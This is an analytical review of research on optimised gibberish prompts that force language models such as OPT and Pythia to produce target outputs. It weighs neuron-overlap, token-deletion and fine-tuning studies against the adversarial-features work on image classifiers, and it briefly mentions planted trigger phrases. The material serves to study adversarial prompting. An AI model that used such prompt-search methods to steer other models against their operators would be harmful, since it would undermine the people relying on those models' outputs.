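Even if a perfect random-weight control showed that token prompts never work before training, all three questions would remain open, because training is necessary for many different kinds of ability. Every training run teaches a model grammar, but whether the model also memorises a particular web page word for word may depend on the order in which that run presented the data. Training can also teach a model to look up an earlier word in the text, which it does constantly, or to react to a trigger phrase that somebody planted in the data, which may have nothing to do with ordinary reading. Developers want some of these abilities and would gladly do without others.

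### Different activity inside the network

The best evidence for a separate way of handling these prompts comes from OPT's feed-forward layers. Each unit in these layers produces a number, and Kervadec and colleagues counted a unit as active for a prompt if the number was positive for more than 20% of the subjects (the places, in the continent task). For two prompts with active units A and B, they computed

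overlap = 100 × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the percentage of the units active for either prompt that are active for both. If each prompt activates 1,000 units and they have 300 in common, the overlap is 300/1,700, or about 18.

Average overlap was between 33 and 66 for two prompts of the same type, such as two human prompts for one task, and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. Human prompts and vectors differed most. Overlap between types tended to be higher on OPT-1.3b than on the smaller OPT-350m, so the difference may shrink as models grow.

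These numbers are hard to interpret. Two random selections of 30% of the units would also have an overlap of about 18, so whether different types of prompt share more units than chance would produce depends on how many units each prompt activates. Human prompts for one task are paraphrases that often share words, which by itself raises their overlap. The paper's pseudo-code also compares every prompt with itself, which always gives 100. If the published averages include those comparisons, removing them would lower a figure of 33 to between 20 and 26 (for tasks with six to ten prompts), which is no higher than the overlap between types. A figure of 66 would still be about 60.

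The model's certainty also varies with the type of prompt. On OPT-1.3b, the entropy of the output probabilities averaged 4.7 for human prompts, 3.9 for token prompts and 2.1 for vectors. With natural logarithms, these values equal the uncertainty of an even choice among about 110, 49 and 8 tokens. Kervadec and colleagues count the low entropy as evidence that the prompts are more than lucky accidents. However, the search directly favours low entropy, because its loss falls when the model concentrates its probability on a few common answers, however the prompt achieves this. Entropy would even be zero for a prompt that made OPT give the same answer to every question with complete confidence, though most of those answers would be wrong.

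Perplexity separates the prompt types on OPT-350m (about 41,000 for token prompts and 600 for human ones) much as it does on the larger model, but a model doesn't need an unusual mechanism to process an improbable input. Attention differed little between prompt types on the larger model, where covering 90% of it took 31% of the positions with human prompts and 29% with either kind of optimised prompt. The gap was wider on OPT-350m, at 34% for human prompts and 23% for vectors.

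Kervadec and colleagues also examined what the distinctive units respond to. They picked units that strongly influenced the output and that one type of prompt activated often and the other two rarely. They ran Wikipedia text through the model and listed the tokens that activated each unit most. On OPT-350m, the units typical of human prompts responded to words like "why", "does" and "noticed". Those typical of token prompts responded largely to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json", and those typical of vectors to punctuation, code fragments and odd characters. On OPT-1.3b, the units typical of token prompts responded to many more ordinary words. Kervadec and colleagues tentatively conclude that machine-optimised prompts rely on less language-like units.

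The selection left only four units for token prompts in each model, out of roughly 200,000 in OPT-1.3b, though looser criteria reportedly gave similar results. Because it picks out the units that differ most between prompt types, it reveals little about the units they share, which may do most of the processing.

Some of the distinctive units responded to optimised prompts across many tasks, which is another reason Kervadec and colleagues think the prompts are more than "lucky connectivity accidents" that each happen to solve one task. They suggest that the pathways arise from the transformer design together with web text that many models share. On this view, the prompts are unintended and use their own pathways, but aren't peculiar to one training run. The study lacks a comparison with random tokens that don't steer the model's output. If those tokens activate the same units, the units may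 only be responding to gibberish.

Kervadec and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell two types of prompt apart, then tested it on tasks it hadn't seen. The classifiers did well above chance on every layer, which supports the claim that the activity differs. About 99.5% of their weights were zero, so a few units are enough to identify the type. Token prompts were generally easier to distinguish from vector prompts than from human prompts, so the two kinds of optimised prompt don't form a single group.

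Melamed and colleagues found the same for ordinary prompts and their jumbled twins, using the activations at the last token. Surprisingly, their classifiers did little better than chance at separating ordinary prompts from random ones, even though random tokens look at least as odd as optimised ones. If that result holds up, the classifiers were detecting something the search had put into the prompts and not just a lack of grammar. But different activity is weak evidence of a different mechanism. A classifier could presumably also tell English from French using a network's activations, and that wouldn't show that the network needs separate mechanisms to name a capital in each language.

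### What happens when the prompts are edited

Rakotonirina and colleagues changed the prompts instead and watched the output. The strings they tried to force were continuations that Pythia-6.9B had written for Wikipedia passages. They left out continuations that were very short or resembled the text that actually followed the passage, since the model might have memorised them. The successful searches gave them 208 sets, each containing an ordinary passage, a ten-token prompt found by the search, and a continuation that both produce. The ordinary passages averaged 39 tokens.

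Their first edit was to delete tokens one at a time for as long as the model still produced the exact continuation. This shortened 73.2% of the token prompts, which lost 2.6 tokens each on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and similar items made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that remained. The strings therefore look so strange partly because they contain padding, since the search has to fill ten slots even when seven tokens would be enough.

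The same procedure shortened over 99.5% of the ordinary passages and removed 61% of their tokens. 95% of the passages lost at least one of their last ten tokens, so the deletions weren't confined to the beginning. Evidently much of an ordinary sentence is unnecessary to the model too, and many of the shortened passages read like telegrams. The comparison isn't quite even, because the passages were four times as long as the token prompts and so had more tokens that could be removed. After the deletions, a passage still had about 15 tokens and a token prompt about 8, so the search had found a shorter text with the same effect.

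In both kinds of prompt, the last token mattered most. Removing or replacing it almost always changed the model's continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues counted how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, the text on which Pythia was trained. Most pairs inside the token prompts never occur there, but the pair formed by the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is about as common as a pair in natural text.

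Melamed and colleagues found a similar concentration when they measured how much the output changed after deleting each token. On a small model trained on children's stories, they tested the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Deleting the full stop produced a divergence of 14.8, deleting "Tom" 7.7 and deleting "played" 2.1. In the sentence's jumbled twin, deleting the full stop produced a divergence of 16.2, and deleting any other token produced no more than 2.8. Across their models, the influential tokens in both kinds of prompt were mostly nouns and punctuation.

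Rakotonirina and colleagues next tried replacing each token left after the deletions with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens had hundreds of unrelated substitutes that worked, while others had only a few, often related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". In one jumbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the end of the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". At least some parts of these strings therefore keep their usual meanings.

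That effect was modest overall. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at the roughly 3% of replacements that changed a single word of the continuation. The replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of these cases, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

Shuffling the tokens ruined both kinds of prompt. BLEU measures how many word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The continuations scored 0.03 after shuffled token prompts and 0.02 after shuffled passages. Keeping the last token in place raised these scores to 0.06 and 0.03. Because all the scores are so close to zero, their similarity is weak evidence that the two kinds of prompt work by the same mechanism.

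The two kinds also differed in some respects. On OLMo-7B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, only 27% of the token prompts had any token that could be removed, while ordinary passages lost about 21 tokens each. Token prompts also use rarer tokens than ordinary prompts. Melamed and colleagues measured how evenly tokens are distributed in each kind, on a scale where 1 means that every token is equally frequent. On Pythia-1.4B, token prompts scored 0.93 and ordinary ones 0.80. But most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, and tokens drawn at random would score close to 1. Without a comparison with random strings, we can't tell whether the search is biased towards rare tokens or, if anything, towards common ones.

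The similarities between token prompts and ordinary passages are evidence that these prompts have some connection with ordinary text. But the choice of prompts may exaggerate the similarities, because Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only successful searches, and every target was a sentence that the model had already written in response to English. Prompts for more unusual targets might look less natural.

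They also ran no random-weight control, so they couldn't tell which of the similarities come from training. The last token might dominate in an untrained transformer too, because the layers pass its embedding straight on to the position that produces the output. One could test this by feeding random tokens to an untrained Pythia, recording its output, and then deleting and replacing tokens in the same way. This needs no prompt search, which is difficult on random weights. If the last token dominated there as well, its importance in token prompts would come from the architecture rather than from training.

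### Bugs, features and images

The phrase "not bugs but features" goes back to research on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do help to classify images, although people don't notice them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the class:

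E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robust if this remains true when an adversary adds the most harmful small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. An example might be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photos of cats. It helps the classifier on normal photos, but an attacker can add it to a photo of a dog without anyone noticing.

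To test the idea, they took photos from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and picked a new class for each at random. They altered each photo slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. A photo that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these photos alone and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels.

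The new labels look like nonsense to a person, but the classifier trained on them got 63.3% of the ordinary photos right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the tiny alterations that is also true of real cats. In a harder version, the new class depended on the old one (every dog might become a cat), so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

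This could also explain transfer, because classifiers trained on similar photos should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the relabelled photos were also most often fooled by adversarial examples from the original network.

Two replies qualified the result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that visible features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random classes, because the alterations also strengthen those features slightly. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that come from aberrations of a classifier rather than properties of the data. According to Ilyas and colleagues, these examples don't transfer to other classifiers, and a new classifier trained on them doesn't perform well.

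Later papers still disagree about the cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepts that the features are more than overfitting to one training set, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

For the images it covers, the relabelling experiment is good evidence against two meanings of "accident". The patterns come from the data, so they aren't peculiar to one run, and the classifier also uses them on ordinary photos. But classifiers with random weights have adversarial examples too, so learned features can't be the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes in a footnote.

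### Does the argument apply to prompts?

Some token prompts fit the argument well. The links between "consecrated" and "bishop", and between "critics" and a quotation from a review, help a model predict ordinary text, and the search uses them.

The comparison with images is loose, however. An attack on an image leaves the picture recognisable, so the hidden pattern contradicts what people can see, whereas a token prompt replaces the whole input and leaves no original content for it to contradict. People can also partly identify the useful tokens in a prompt. The four members of Rakotonirina's team read the token prompts alongside their continuations and marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the tokens that looked unimportant.

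Pretraining accidents explain vector prompts less well, because these prompts could make an untrained BERT repeat a common answer even though it had learned no features from text.

The closest published counterpart to the relabelling experiment is a fine-tuning test in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. The researchers took 1,000 instructions with good answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and used a search to turn each one into jumbled text. They fine-tuned three models on the jumbled instructions paired with the normal answers. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies with the readable instructions, with no instructions, or with random tokens. The table gives average percentage accuracy on MixEval, a collection of ordinary benchmark questions.

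| Model | Readable instructions | Jumbled instructions | No instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0 | 74.8 | 63.1 | 62.7 |

Models fine-tuned without any instructions did fairly well, so much of the performance came from the answers and from what the models had learned before fine-tuning. Jumbled instructions still gave most of the improvement that readable ones did, so they must contain usable information.

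That information may be the original words, many of which survive the search. Goh found a similar leak in the images. When the researchers removed the original words from the starting point and barred them as replacements, the results became much worse. They also measured how much each token affected the network's final state, and the surviving original words usually mattered more than the tokens around them. Fine-tuning on shuffled words with random additions would show how much the search itself contributes, but they used that control only for answering questions.

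One comparison offers evidence against a keyword explanation. On simple arithmetic problems, four models got between 41% and 75% right with the jumbled text, but only between 12% and 25% when given just the 70% of the original tokens that a standard method rated most important. However, in the paper's printed example, the shortened problem is missing a number needed for the answer, while the jumbled version keeps all the needed numbers. A model couldn't solve a problem without a number it needs, however well it uses keywords.

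Another experiment suggests that jumbled strings share patterns that models can learn. Models fine-tuned on jumbled arithmetic problems solved 31.8% of new jumbled ones, compared with 20.6% for models fine-tuned on the readable versions. However, the same search produced both the training and test strings, so the patterns may come from that search and not from language models in general.

A closer copy of the image experiment would train a new network from scratch on token prompts paired with the sentences they force, then test how well it predicts the continuations of ordinary passages. Because the sentences alone would teach the network a good deal of English, a second network would train on the same prompts and sentences paired at random. If the first network did better, the jumbled prompts would contain associations that also hold in ordinary text. The search for prompts would have to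 start from random tokens and exclude the target sentence's words, so that the target could not leak into the prompt. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Can both views be true?

The evidence for a separate pathway and the evidence for ordinary processing come from different kinds of measurement, so the two findings may be compatible. Kervadec and colleagues recorded which units were active, while Rakotonirina and colleagues recorded how the output changed when they edited the input. Two prompts can activate different units and still both depend mainly on their last token. Each prompt in the OPT study also had to work for hundreds of subjects, while each prompt in the Pythia study had to produce one sentence. Pythia-6.9B is about five times the size of OPT-1.3b, and the overlap between human and optimised prompts seemed to grow with model size.

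The most direct test comes from Melamed and colleagues, who expected optimised prompts to depend more heavily than ordinary ones on the features that distinguish the two. They set to zero the features that best separated the two kinds of prompt at each layer, then counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. Zeroing these features disrupted the output more than zeroing random ones, but in most layers it affected both kinds of prompt about equally.

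The features that distinguish optimised prompts therefore also seem to matter for ordinary text, which is evidence against a separate pathway for token prompts. The test isn't decisive, because the features that differ most between two inputs may not be the ones that produce the answer, and a pathway spread over many features could still work after losing a few.

They also converted each layer's activations into token probabilities to see how the prediction develops. In chat-tuned models, a prompt and its twin gave similar probabilities in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few. The final agreement was guaranteed because they had kept only twins with nearly the same final effect. The divergence in the middle layers is more informative. It fits the different activity that Kervadec and colleagues saw in OPT, but it would also fit a network that first detects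 how odd the text is and then uses the same associations between words.

The answer depends largely on what counts as ordinary text. Web pages contain code, menus, keyword lists and broken markup as well as prose, and a model trained on them has to predict all of it. Units that respond to "json" or to rows of punctuation may not be linguistic, but training data activate them constantly. A jumbled prompt could activate them because it resembles part of a web page, while the model still gets the answer from the same link between "Tehran" and "Iran" that it would use for a sentence. Kervadec and colleagues would then be right about the activity, and Rakotonirina and colleagues would also be right that the prompts arise from normal processing.

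This explanation could be tested by measuring the overlap between token prompts and real text that isn't prose, such as code, headlines and lists of search terms. If it were as high as the overlap among token prompts themselves, that would mean pretraining had built the supposed special pathway for real data. A separate pathway would be more plausible if the overlap were as low as that between token prompts and human prompts. Random tokens with no useful effect would control for gibberish.

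Disabling units would then show whether the differences matter. There would be good evidence for two pathways if disabling the units typical of token prompts stopped those prompts from working but left prose and code unaffected, and disabling the units typical of human prompts did the reverse. If the damage always affected both kinds of prompt, the units would be shared.

The case for a separate pathway is stronger for vector prompts. They produced activity in OPT that differed most from the activity produced by human prompts, and they activated far more units in the first layer. They match no token, so training can't have prepared the network for them directly. However, vector prompts on trained BERT also gave correct answers that couldn't be predicted from the facts used in the search, which suggests that they retrieve facts stored during pretraining. They may enter the network in an unusual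 way and then rely on the same stored associations as a sentence does. One could test this by disabling the units that a readable prompt needs for a particular fact and checking whether the vector prompt also stops retrieving that fact.
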